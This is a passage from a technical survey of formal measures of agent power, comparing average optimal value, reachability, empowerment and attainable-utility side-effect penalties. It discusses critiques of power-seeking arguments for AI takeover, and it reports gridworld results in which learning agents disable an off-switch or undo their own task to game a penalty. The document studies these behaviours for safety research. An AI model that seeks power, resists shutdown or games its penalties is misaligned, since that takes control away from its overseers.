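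These definitions cover several familiar claims. Survival never reduces the set if a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never reduces it either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so strict containment is rare. Relabelling the outcomes makes more situations comparable but has a drawback, shown in the third row.

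Tarsney's counterexample for that row has three outcomes. The first option gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first option's lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so the second option contains a copy of the first plus an extra lottery. Yet the agent takes the first option whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and otherwise takes the second option, so each is equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery never changes which option wins, but it increases the second option's margin when that option wins, and so raises its average optimal value. With independent uniform utilities, the average is 0.500 for the first option and 0.528 for the second.

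None of the four definitions can compare every pair of situations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict a random agent's choices in this way. The proof uses two kinds of power that different goals value differently. With four outcomes, it works like this:

- In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets equal chances of the other three.
- In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to ½, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

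An easy-to-please agent, with a utility of 1 for all outcomes but one, gets 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Neither distribution exactly satisfies Tarsney's conditions, but distributions that do can be arbitrarily close to either one. Unless we know something about which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which situation a random agent will probably choose.

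Average optimal value gives a complete ranking because someone has already specified the distribution. With independent uniform utilities, both of these situations average exactly 0.6. The first would rank higher if easy-to-please agents were more common, and the second would rank higher if hard-to-please agents were. Tarsney also considers the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all possible events. This measure also depends on a choice of distribution, though it may not seem to, because it is the average optimal value when rewards are 1 on the outcomes in an event and 0 elsewhere, with every such reward equally likely. The theorem therefore applies to it as it does to any other complete ranking.

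The first definition carries over to linear rewards without assuming symmetry. If one state makes available every lottery over rooms that another does, its set of feature totals also includes the other's, so its average is at least as high for any features and weights. The converse is false, because closing D removes lotteries but leaves the triangle unchanged. The definitions that relabel outcomes do not carry over in general, for the same reason that the permutation theorem for POWER did not.

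Tarsney concludes that power is a useful means to many ends, but that this may predict little when every agent must give up some options to gain others. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that much power has almost every lottery available, so these trade-offs matter much less.

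An agent can also have power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping someone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. A high average for one agent is therefore not evidence that others have lost anything. To check whether they have, one would have to compute their averages too.

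### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

The theorems of Turner and colleagues have a role in a larger argument, that advanced AI systems would seek power and might take it from humanity. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) was Thorstad's earlier criticism of that use, and Tarsney's paper is partly a response to it. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

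- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Average optimal value supports only the first. Thorstad's example is that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. In the formal setting, the reward includes the harm done along the way, so an agent whose weights heavily penalise harm will turn down a powerful state if reaching it does enough damage.

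A related objection is that the theorems support conclusions about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which differ from the conclusion the argument requires. Thorstad grants that an agent that set out to disempower people might resist being switched off, but this does not show that an agent would set out to disempower people. Thorstad also cites Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

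The third objection is that counting permutations doesn't show how likely an agent is to have harmful goals. Thorstad takes the most natural meaning of the count to be that an agent with safe goals is lucky, since it could easily have had a reshuffled version of them. To dispute this, Thorstad imagines someone who helps an old woman across the street instead of robbing her. The person could also have blackmailed or murdered her, and each additional possible crime increases the number of permutations that favour harming her. But the list of possible crimes hardly affects how likely this person was to become a criminal. That depends on how people acquire their values, and the same is true of trained agents.

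One reply is that the tendency does not depend on agents being optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any decision procedure that can be redirected by changing its inputs, such as its reward function. Suppose that for every input that leads it to a small set of outcomes, n permutations of that input lead it to a larger set, and that permuting different inputs never gives the same result. Then among the permutations of any input, at least n times as many lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In their simplest case, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Each utility function that makes death the best outcome has two permuted versions that make one of the fruits best.

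This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the theorems because real agents are not optimal. People can, almost by definition, redirect a learning method that can train an agent for many different tasks. But the result does not answer Thorstad's third objection, because it counts permutations and gives no probability that training will produce each one. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power, and that the results are not a concern if an agent's goals match human interests.

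People also disagree about what counts as a separate option. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes a critic, ofer, who holds that POWER depends on arbitrary modelling choices unless one chooses the reward distribution well. For instance, one could describe a single state as a million states that look alike to us, or make each state record everything the agent has done so far. In the second case, the graph unrolls into a tree in which every state has the same number of branches, and all states have equal power. *MDPs are not subjective* replies that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the states, so the modeller isn't free to choose them.

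That reply works when the environment is only redescribed, but less well against Thorstad's Dreamland, where someone actually adds a large network of harmless states. Linear rewards avoid both problems, as they did with the 97 empty rooms, but only because we make the judgement when we choose the features.

Turner and Tadepalli come close to this setting in their analysis of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They consider rewards that give a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet the agent holds at the end. These rewards are linear in four features, and they permute the four weights instead of the rewards of individual states, so every permuted reward is still linear. If a trained agent stays in the first room because it holds a key and keys are worth more than swords, swapping those two weights can make it leave to get a sword.

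This avoids the difficulty with permuting the rewards of individual states, but it gives a weaker conclusion in the four rooms. Exchanging the two weights turns an agent that prefers A into one that prefers B, but an agent that prefers C still prefers C, because its two negative weights are still negative after the exchange. To conclude that most agents would leave C for A or B, we need to know how often both weights are negative. This happens 25% of the time on the circle, but most of the time for some other distributions.

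## Comparing the average with reachability of states

Another way to measure an agent's options is by which states it can reach. This measure is close to an average optimal value in which each goal is to be in a single state, although it seems to require neither features nor a distribution of goals. It can therefore disagree with an average over other kinds of goals.

### Plain, discounted and relative reachability

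Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage agents from causing damage that their designers had not thought to forbid. They define the discounted reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If it never arrives, γᴺ counts as 0. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in one step has a reachability of 0.9, and a state ten steps away has 0.349. As γ approaches 1, delay stops mattering, and R approaches the highest probability of ever getting to y. This limit is plain, or undiscounted, reachability.

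A reachability penalty compares the current state with a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. Without discounting, any change that the agent cannot undo receives the maximum penalty of 1, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more does not increase the penalty.

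Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(current; baseline) = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0).

Only losses count, so making one state easier to reach does not compensate for making another harder to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, and after breaking both it can reach only one. Compared with leaving both intact, the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is ½ for breaking one vase and ¾ for breaking two, while unreachability is 1 in both cases. With discounting, the penalty for breaking one vase is (1+γ)/4, slightly less than ½, because one of the two lost states was a step away from the state with both intact.

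### Reachability as a support function

Suppose that each state has its own one-hot feature, and take the reward direction with weight 1 on y and 0 on every other state. The best policy goes to y and stays there if it can. It then collects γᴺ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γᴺ/(1−γ), so

R(x; y) = (1−γ) × h(direction of y),

where h is the support function of the achievable set at x. In the four rooms at γ = 0.9, an agent that heads for A has an occupancy of 9 there, and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is A's discounted reachability.

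Krakovna and colleagues prove a related result for large worlds, where an agent may be unable to reach an exact state but able to reach a similar one. They give partial credit for reaching similar states and show that this version becomes ordinary reachability when only an exact match counts. Their proof counts every step after arrival, so it also assumes that the agent can stay there.

If the agent can stay in every state, the average reachability of all states is 1−γ times the average optimal value under Ollivier's goal-reaching prior, which puts all the reward on one random state. Counting reachable states therefore involves a narrow distribution of goals, with none for avoiding a state or dividing time between several. Relative reachability uses the same single-state rewards, but compares the current state with the baseline separately for each one before averaging. An average over normal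 or spherical weights also includes every combination of these rewards.

Mixtures matter when some outcomes are available only together. Turner and colleagues compare two small worlds in which the agent passes through one of two intermediate states and then enters one of two final states. In the first world, each intermediate state leads to a different final state, while in the second, each leads to both. Each state is equally reachable from the start in both worlds, but the agent can choose its intermediate and final states independently only in the second. When the agent stays in the final state it enters, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ = ½, the start has a POWER of 0.617 in the first world and 0.667 in the second.

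### States the agent can visit but not hold

If the agent cannot stay in y, multiplying by 1−γ gives too low a reachability. The general rule is to divide by what the agent could collect if it started in y:

R(x; y) = [h(direction of y) at x] / [h(direction of y) at y].

This works because the agent collects nothing before it reaches y, and from then on it can do as well as an agent that starts there. If the agent can stay in y, the denominator is 1/(1−γ). If it can be in y only every other step, the denominator is 1/(1−γ²), which is about half as large when γ is close to 1.

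If the agent can never return to y, the denominator is 1, so reachability equals optimal value. Krakovna and colleagues give this as the condition under which rewards on single states reproduce their measure. Naiff and Goel (2023), in the review *Low-impact agency*, equate reachability with optimal value without stating this condition. Their formula is correct only if the agent collects the reward just once.

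Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for two states that differ in what the agent can do after moving to a neighbouring state. From the first, it must leave the neighbour at once, and from the second, it can stay there. The neighbour is one step away in both cases, so the two states have the same discounted reachability. But with independent uniform rewards, POWER tends to 7/12 for the first state and 2/3 for the second as γ approaches 1.

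The option of moving to the neighbour for good adds 1/6 to the 1/2 per step that the agent earns on average by staying put. If the agent can be there only every other step, the gain is halved to 1/12, which brings the average to 7/12. If it must spend nine steps at home for each one at the neighbour, the gain is only 1/60. If it can visit only once, the gain is zero in the limit, although the neighbour is just as reachable.

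Reachability is the better measure for goals that the agent needs to achieve only once, such as delivering a parcel. Success at a goal like keeping a building warm depends on how much of the time the agent can maintain that state, which average optimal value takes into account.

### Losing one of four rooms

In the four rooms, closing any one room lowers the average undiscounted reachability of the rooms by ¼. But the average optimal value on the circle falls most when A or B is closed, less when C is closed, and not at all when D is closed. The features cause this difference. If each room had its own independent reward, closing any one of them would lower the average optimal value by the same amount.

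Reachability also doesn't account for substitutes. When the distant room E is open, losing A makes no difference to any linear goal, but it still reduces the number of reachable rooms by one. If A holds the only copy of an archive and the features don't include archives, reachability is the safer measure because it still falls when A is lost. But if the rooms matter only for the two features, reachability mistakenly gives an agent as much reason to protect D as to protect A.

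Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Weighting would bring back the choice of goals that simply counting reachable states seemed to avoid.

Like POWER with independent rewards, a count of reachable states depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rejects single states as goals partly because they would cause problems when someone refines the world model. For example, if a modeller divides room A into ten spots with the same features, closing A removes 10 of 13 reachable places instead of 1 of 4.

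### A coin flip between A and B

Suppose the agent has only one action, which leads to room A or room B with equal probability. The undiscounted reachability of each room is ½. The achievable set is the single point (½, ½), so with symmetric weights the average optimal value is 0. If the agent could previously choose between A and B, it has lost half of its reachability but all of its average optimal value.

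Half credit for a 50% chance is reasonable when the goal is to preserve particular things. A conservation programme that gives each of two species a 50% chance of survival is better than one that lets both die out. But half credit is too much for a measure of control. An agent sent to A or B by a coin flip has no choice, and neither does an agent that can only go to A, yet the reachabilities of A and B add up to 1 for both agents.

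The coin flip has value if the agent can decline it and go to C instead. The average optimal value on the circle is then 0.225, because the agent can accept the coin flip when w₁ + w₂ is positive and go to C otherwise.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure of the power they want AI systems to preserve for people, and it ranks the coin flip even lower. They start from the discounted probability that a person attains each of many possible goals, which they call a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They raise each probability to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2), add the results and take the logarithm to base 2. The exponent follows from a reliability axiom, under which a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses.

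If we ignore discounting and count only the goals of being in A and being in B, the three measures give:

| What the agent can do | Reachability of A and B | Average optimal value on the circle | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A or B | 1 and 1 | 0.450 | 1 bit |
| Go only to A | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Flip a coin between A and B | ½ and ½ | 0 | −1 bit |

Ranking the coin flip below a guaranteed trip to A seems odd, since neither agent controls anything. Heitzig and Potham's goals can also be sets of states, so we could add the goal of being in either room, which the coin flip always achieves. This raises all three scores but doesn't change their order.

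### Halving the number of options

If an agent can reach 100 rooms and half of them close, its reachability falls by half. If each room has an independent reward, the average optimal value falls by 10% for normally distributed rewards and 1% for uniformly distributed ones. If rewards are linear in a few features, the effect depends on which rooms close, and the average does not change if the remaining rooms still include every corner of the achievable set.

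With independent rewards, the closures remove the best room for half of all goals, but the best remaining room is usually a good substitute. When the best room is closed, the average loss is 0.52 with normal rewards and 0.02 with uniform ones. If the goal is to be in one particular room, there is no substitute, so the closures make half of these goals impossible. The average is the better measure when the remaining options can replace the lost ones. For example, someone who can no longer visit half of a city's hundred restaurants can still eat well. Reachability is the better measure when they can't, as when a museum loses half of its collection.

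Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, gives a third answer. It is the most information that an agent's choice of actions can convey about its future state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that, in a deterministic world, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Halving the number of reachable rooms therefore lowers it by exactly one bit, whether the agent starts with 100 rooms or 4. Heitzig and Potham's measure equals log₂ k when a person can attain k goals with certainty, so halving k also lowers that measure by one bit.

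Closing rooms can increase a person's power if the person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the intended option out of k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 3, the person succeeds 17% of the time with 100 rooms and 29% with 50. Closing half of the 100 rooms therefore raises the person's power from 1.51 to 2.08 bits, and power is highest with about 19 rooms. Average optimal value can never rise when rooms close, because it is calculated for an agent that always makes the best choice.

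Each time an agent breaks a vase, it also halves the number of combinations of intact and broken vases it can reach. The table below shows the effect of breaking some of ten vases, compared with a baseline in which all ten are intact, without discounting. The last column uses one feature per vase and standard normal weights, and ignores the time it takes to break a vase.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Empowerment lost | Fall in average optimal value |
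|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 bit | 0.399 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.750 | 2 bits | 0.798 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 5 bits | 1.995 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 10 bits | 3.989 |

Relative reachability only partly solves the problem with unreachability. Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so if an agent had already broken ten of a hundred vases, breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. With one feature per vase, the average falls by the same amount each time. The average therefore handles repeated damage of the same kind better, provided that someone thought to include the vases among the features.

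### Empowerment and substitutions

Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty on lost empowerment and found that it would not detect an agent replacing one reachable state with another. In their example with two vases, suppose the agent breaks vase 1 in a world where vase 2 would otherwise have broken. It can reach two states either way, so its empowerment is unchanged. Relative reachability gives a penalty of ¼, because the agent can no longer reach the state where vase 1 is intact and vase 2 is broken. In another of their examples, an agent takes a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt and replaces it with a vase. The vase is destroyed at the end of the belt, but empowerment could stay the same.

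Average optimal value has the same weakness. On the circle, the average is 0.318 for an agent that can reach A and C, and also for one that can reach B and C. But replacing A with B changes the optimal value by 0.450 on average, ignoring the sign. The increases and decreases cancel only because we average each state's values before comparing them. Relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty avoid this by comparing the values for each goal before averaging.

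Turner and colleagues raise two other objections to empowerment. It requires a fixed number of steps (the horizon), and in one of their examples its value alternates between odd and even horizons, so it has no limit as the horizon grows. At every horizon, it also gives the same value to the two worlds with intermediate and final states. They acknowledge that measuring information about the agent's whole path would probably fix both problems.

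Ji and colleagues prove a direct link between empowerment and average reward. They use Ollivier's white noise prior with every state weighted equally. With n states, each state's reward has variance n, so splitting every state into equal parts does not change the distribution of returns. The agent has a set of skills and uses the best one for each reward function. Its average return is then a Gaussian width, and is at least about half of the information the skills convey, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

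This guarantee is weak when there are many options. If we ignore the start state, an agent that can move to any of n rooms and stay there has an average of 0.80 for two rooms, where the guarantee is 0.34. For 100 rooms, the average is 25.1 and the guarantee is 2.3.

The guarantee also allows the two measures to rank states differently. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can choose reliably between two outcomes with one that offers three outcomes less reliably. Suppose one agent can choose between two rooms and always reaches the one it chooses. Another chooses among three, but reaches the intended room only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The agent with two rooms has more empowerment, 1 bit against 0.66. But with independent standard normal rewards, the agent with three rooms has a higher average, 0.592 against 0.564. Its total reachability is also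 higher, 2.4 against 2.

The two measures can be arbitrarily far apart when states form a continuum. Ji and colleagues show that an agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same place. Empowerment then grows without bound as skills are added, but the agent gains almost nothing for any reward that varies smoothly from place to place. Adding more such skills would also barely raise an average over linear rewards, as long as nearby places have similar features.

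### The gridworld experiments of 2018 and 2019

A later version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper compared unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility as penalties in small grid worlds. Attainable utility measures the average change in optimal value across a set of reward functions. At each step the agent received the task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets the penalty's strength. The experiments combined these measures with three baselines:

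- the starting state of the world;
- inaction, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted;
- stepwise inaction, meaning the state if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

The agents learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled performance so that 1 was optimal and 0 was what an agent earned with the unsafe behaviour.

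In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Without a penalty, agents took the shortest route and scored 0. The unreachability penalty did not help with any baseline, because both routes get the maximum penalty. Even after pushing the box aside, the agent cannot restore the exact original state, since moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Relative reachability and attainable utility gave near-optimal results with every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out many more future states than a box pushed to the side.

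The Sushi world tests for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led agents to remove the dish, because eating it is irreversible. Unreachability avoided this, but only because its penalty was always at the maximum, whatever the agent did. With the other two baselines, all three measures gave near-optimal results.

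In the Vase world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty made the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this if it counted only losses of reachability, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. Every measure worked with the stepwise baseline.

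| Measure | Box, all baselines | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails | passes | passes only if undiscounted |
| Relative reachability | passes | fails | passes only if undiscounted and counting only losses |
| Attainable utility (discounted only) | passes | fails | mixed if counting only losses, otherwise fails |

The Box result is good evidence against plain unreachability. But these tests are little help in choosing between relative reachability and attainable utility, which both worked in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline. None of the worlds includes a coin flip that the agent cannot influence or a choice between a few good options and many similar ones. The researchers also chose the best β for each penalty in each world from eight values, using a performance score that the agent never saw. The results therefore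 show that a suitable β exists, but a designer who doesn't know what the side effects are would have no such score for finding it.

*Conservative Agency* reports a clearer difference. Relative reachability failed two of five tests, while attainable utility passed all five. However, variants of attainable utility failed the same two tests for reasons unrelated to reachability. In one test, the agent can disable its off-switch. Relative reachability did not prevent this because avoiding shutdown does not reduce what the agent can reach, and attainable utility also failed when it counted only decreases. The other test checked for offsetting, and both measures failed it with the inaction baseline. Undiscounted reachability passes this test.

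Krakovna and colleagues also found that penalizing increases as well as decreases kept agents from disabling an off-switch under the inaction baseline. But they point out that such a penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome.

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical beyond small grids, so Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states. Attainable utility requires only a list of reward functions. Recent work such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this approach by replacing optimal values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting the penalty's strength during use.

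## Testing what the chosen features hide

An average over linear rewards can't detect a loss that leaves the feature totals unchanged. Sampling more reward weights doesn't help, because the features don't capture the loss. Detecting it requires testing the features themselves.

### Features as a projection

A policy's feature totals are μ = Φρ, where ρ is its occupancy vector and each column of Φ contains the features of one state. A shift from ρ to ρ′ therefore leaves the totals unchanged whenever Φ(ρ − ρ′) = 0. If a change to the environment only replaces occupancy vectors with others that have the same totals, the set of achievable totals stays the same, and so does the average optimal value under any distribution of weights.

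There are three independent ways to shift time between the four rooms, but only two features. Exchanging D for a lottery over A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% leaves both feature totals unchanged. With one-hot features, the rooms are the corners of a tetrahedron. The two features flatten it into a triangle with D inside.

That shift is harmless if people care only about the two features. Suppose a fifth room, F, has the same features as A, (1, 0), but holds the only living seeds of a plant. With standard normal weights, the average optimal value is 0.681 whether F is open or closed. If we add a third feature, equal to 1 in F and 0 elsewhere, the average with F open rises to 0.911, and closing F lowers it by 0.230.

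### Goals that are nearly linear

If a goal's reward differs from some linear reward by at most ε in every state, then any fixed policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most ε/(1−γ). The same limit applies to the optimal values, because the best policy for either reward loses at most that much under the other. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, a tenth of the range of possible values when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the best policy for the linear reward can fall short of the goal's optimal value by up to twice the limit, or 20.

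After the two adjustments used for POWER, the limit is ε. The same limit applies to the average if every goal is within ε of its own linear reward. It is often too loose for comparing states. On the circle, with D open, closing A leaves an average of 0.348 and closing C leaves 0.467. If ε = 0.1, each figure could be off by 0.1, so the limit isn't tight enough to show which closure is worse.

ε is large when a goal depends on a difference that the features hide. Every linear reward gives A and F the same value, so if the goal is worth 1 in F and 0 in A, the linear reward must be wrong by at least ½ in one of them. At γ = 0.99, the limit is then at least 50.

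Fitting the weights by least squares makes this easy to overlook, because a small average error can hide a large error in one state. Suppose 1% of the data comes from F, the rest comes equally from the other four rooms, and the goal is worth 1 in F and 0 elsewhere. The best fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.098, which could be mistaken for ε = 0.1, but its error in F is 0.96.

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) gives a guarantee that doesn't require linear rewards. Its method, the forward-backward representation, approximates how much time each policy spends in each state by multiplying two learned vectors, one for the starting point and one for the destination. If the average error of these products, measured relative to the data, is at most ε from every starting point, the resulting policy is within 3ε/(1−γ) of optimal for rewards between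 −1 and 1.

But a small ε is hard to achieve with short vectors, and Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with the destination vectors as zero. They also deliberately restrict these vectors in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, making them depend only on the player's position so that learning is easier. The agent can then pursue any goal about its position, linear or not, but an average over those goals would omit everything else on the screen.

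### Random features and learned features

Suppose we give every state k features drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and draw a weight vector of length 1. Each state's reward is then standard normal and independent of the others. Averaged over many such feature maps, the average optimal value therefore equals the average for independent standard normal rewards on all states. If the weights are standard normal instead, this value is multiplied by the mean length of the weight vector.

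A single feature map doesn't have this property. For four rooms with independent normal rewards, the average optimal value is 1.029. With one random feature and a weight of 1 or −1, the average is half the gap between the highest and lowest feature values. Its mean over maps is also 1.029, but its standard deviation is 0.44. Closing either of the two rooms with middle feature values never changes the average. With two random features, one room falls inside the triangle formed by the other three in about 35% of maps, and closing that room doesn't change the average either.

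Someone using random features can draw a new set and see whether the ranking of states changes. Retraining learned features is a weaker test, because if the training objective gives no reason to encode the seeds in room F, the features will probably omit them every time. For example, the encoder in the SafeLife experiments learned to compress what was on the screen, which may not favour the things people would miss if they were gone.

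### Comparing distances

The Sudakov–Fernique inequality limits how a feature map can change the Gaussian width. It concerns two lists of jointly normal variables with mean zero, X₁, …, Xₙ and Y₁, …, Yₙ. If E[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²] ≤ E[(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)²] for every pair, then E[max Xᵢ] ≤ E[max Yᵢ].

Let the Y's be the values of the corner policies under independent normal rewards on states, and the X's their values under normal weights on the features. The expected squared difference between two policies' values is then the squared distance between their feature totals for X, and between their occupancies for Y. So if the features don't increase any distance between occupancies, going from occupancies to feature totals cannot increase the Gaussian width.

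With one-hot features, every pair of the four rooms is √2 apart. With the two original features, no pair is further apart than that, and the width falls from 1.029 to 0.681. Adding room E at (10, 0) puts some rooms more than √2 apart and raises the width to 4.20.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the width. If the features keep every distance to at least c times the original, the width is also at least c times the original. C and D are the closest pair, at 0.3 times their original distance, so the width must be at least 0.309. If two rooms have identical features, c is zero and there is no useful lower bound.

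Neither bound guarantees that rankings by width stay the same. With independent normal rewards, a choice between A and B and a choice between C and D both have a width of 0.564. With the two features, the width stays at 0.564 for A and B but falls to 0.169 for C and D.

Enough random features will approximately preserve the width. By the standard argument behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, about 3,700 random features, suitably scaled, keep all distances among a million one-hot rooms within 11%, with 99% probability. Applying Sudakov–Fernique in both directions then shows that the width stays within 11% too. But the number of features needed grows with the logarithm of the number of corners, and an environment can have up to |A|^|S| corners. In the worst case, this method would therefore need more features than there are states, while one-hot features would preserve the width exactly.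 An 11% error can also hide the loss of a single room.

### When a few features are enough

A few features are enough to describe any goal if the environment offers few kinds of control. For example, in a world with a thousand states, every action might draw the next state from one of three fixed probability distributions. For any reward, only the average reward under each distribution matters after the first step, so three numbers describe the goal completely.

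Touati and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = χ(s, a)·μ(s′)·ρ(s′),

where χ and μ are vectors with k entries (this μ is not a feature total) and ρ(s′) is the share of the data from state s′. Then using μ as the features gives optimal policies for every reward function, linear or not. The reason is that a reward affects future values only through the k sums of μ(s′)r(s′)ρ(s′) over states, and a linear reward can match all of them. In terms of the projection, occupancies after the first step lie in a space of at most k dimensions, so the features don't flatten anything the agent could achieve.

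This condition rarely holds exactly. In the four rooms, each action leads to a different room with certainty, so k would have to be 4. In physical systems with short time steps, the next state is always close to the current one, so the transition matrix is nearly the identity, which is as far from low rank as possible.

A few patterns can describe movement over long periods better than they describe a single step. For a random walk on a ring of 100 positions, half of the eigenvalues of the one-step transition matrix exceed 0.7 in size, so a few patterns cannot describe it well. But at γ = 0.99, the eigenvalues of the discounted sum over all future steps range from 100 for a constant pattern, through 5 for a wave that repeats ten times around the ring, to 0.5 for a pattern that alternates at every position. A few slow patterns therefore capture most of the long-run differences. They lose fine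 local detail, which matches the local blurring of rewards that Touati and Ollivier observed in their experiments.

The ring also shows how much the choice of features matters. Touati and colleagues point out that two features, the cosine and sine of the position, are enough for an agent to reach any chosen position on a ring of any size. These features place the positions on a circle, so each position is a corner of the achievable set if the agent can stay where it stops. On a square grid that wraps around at the edges, four such features are enough to reach every cell.

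But reaching one position is a narrow kind of goal. If the goal is to be at either of two opposite positions and the data covers the ring evenly, the two feature vectors cancel and the fitted weights are zero. The features also give neighbouring positions similar rewards, so one can nearly replace another. If the agent can choose among 12 positions, losing one lowers the average optimal value by 0.6%, compared with 2.6% for independent rewards.

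Coordinates do worse, although they look like a more natural choice. Touati and colleagues tested the forward-backward method and ten ways of choosing features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. In a maze, methods that learned features by compressing or predicting the agent's state failed. According to the paper, the coordinates (x, y) already describe the state well, so these methods had nothing to learn. But a reward of the form ax + by always sends the agent towards an edge rather than to a goal in the middle.

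Averaged over all the tasks, the forward-backward method reached 81% of the score of an agent trained directly on each reward. Laplacian eigenfunctions came second at 74%. These are the patterns over states that change most slowly as the agent moves around. On the ring, they are the constant pattern, the cosine and the sine. Random features did well with a four-legged robot but not consistently elsewhere.

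*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the predicted optimal values for some rewards have arbitrarily large errors, which seems to rule out any small set of features.

This does not contradict the result for low-rank dynamics. Zheng and colleagues include the current state and action in the time they count, which requires a separate dimension for each state-action pair. Touati and colleagues start counting at the next state, so a few dimensions can be enough. The error can be arbitrarily large because multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies the error too. But for rewards between 0 and 1, optimal values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so an estimate in that range cannot be wrong by more than 1/(1−γ).

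The paper's experiments suggest that training can be a separate source of error. In a world with three states and three actions, the forward-backward method had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. A simpler version, which learns the occupancies of one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, reached errors below one in ten million within 40,000 steps. Across ten larger domains, it scored 24% higher on average than the forward-backward method. It would still tend to underestimate the average optimal value, because one round of improvement may fall short of the best policy.

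### The best features for random rewards

Ollivier links the choice of which k features to keep to the average optimal value over linear rewards. Suppose rewards are white noise, and the agent learns only the weights w that best fit its reward. All the rewards that give the same weights average out to the linear reward w·φ, so the best the agent can do is optimize w·φ. Its average return under its true rewards then equals the average optimal value over linear rewards.

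An agent that knew its whole reward would earn the all-states average, which is at least as high as the average for the chosen features. The gap between the two is how much the agent loses, on average over rewards, because of what the features hide. If the data covers the four rooms equally, the all-states average is 2.06 and the average for the two original features is 1.33.

Ollivier proposes training the features to raise this number. For four rooms, we can work out the best pair by hand. It places three rooms at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth in the centre:

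| Features | Average | Share of all-states average | Rooms that could close unnoticed | Rooms the agent can reach when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per room | 2.06 | 100% | none | 4 |
| Triangle with one room in the centre | 1.69 | 82% | 1 | 3 |
| Rooms at the corners of a square | 1.60 | 78% | none | 4 |
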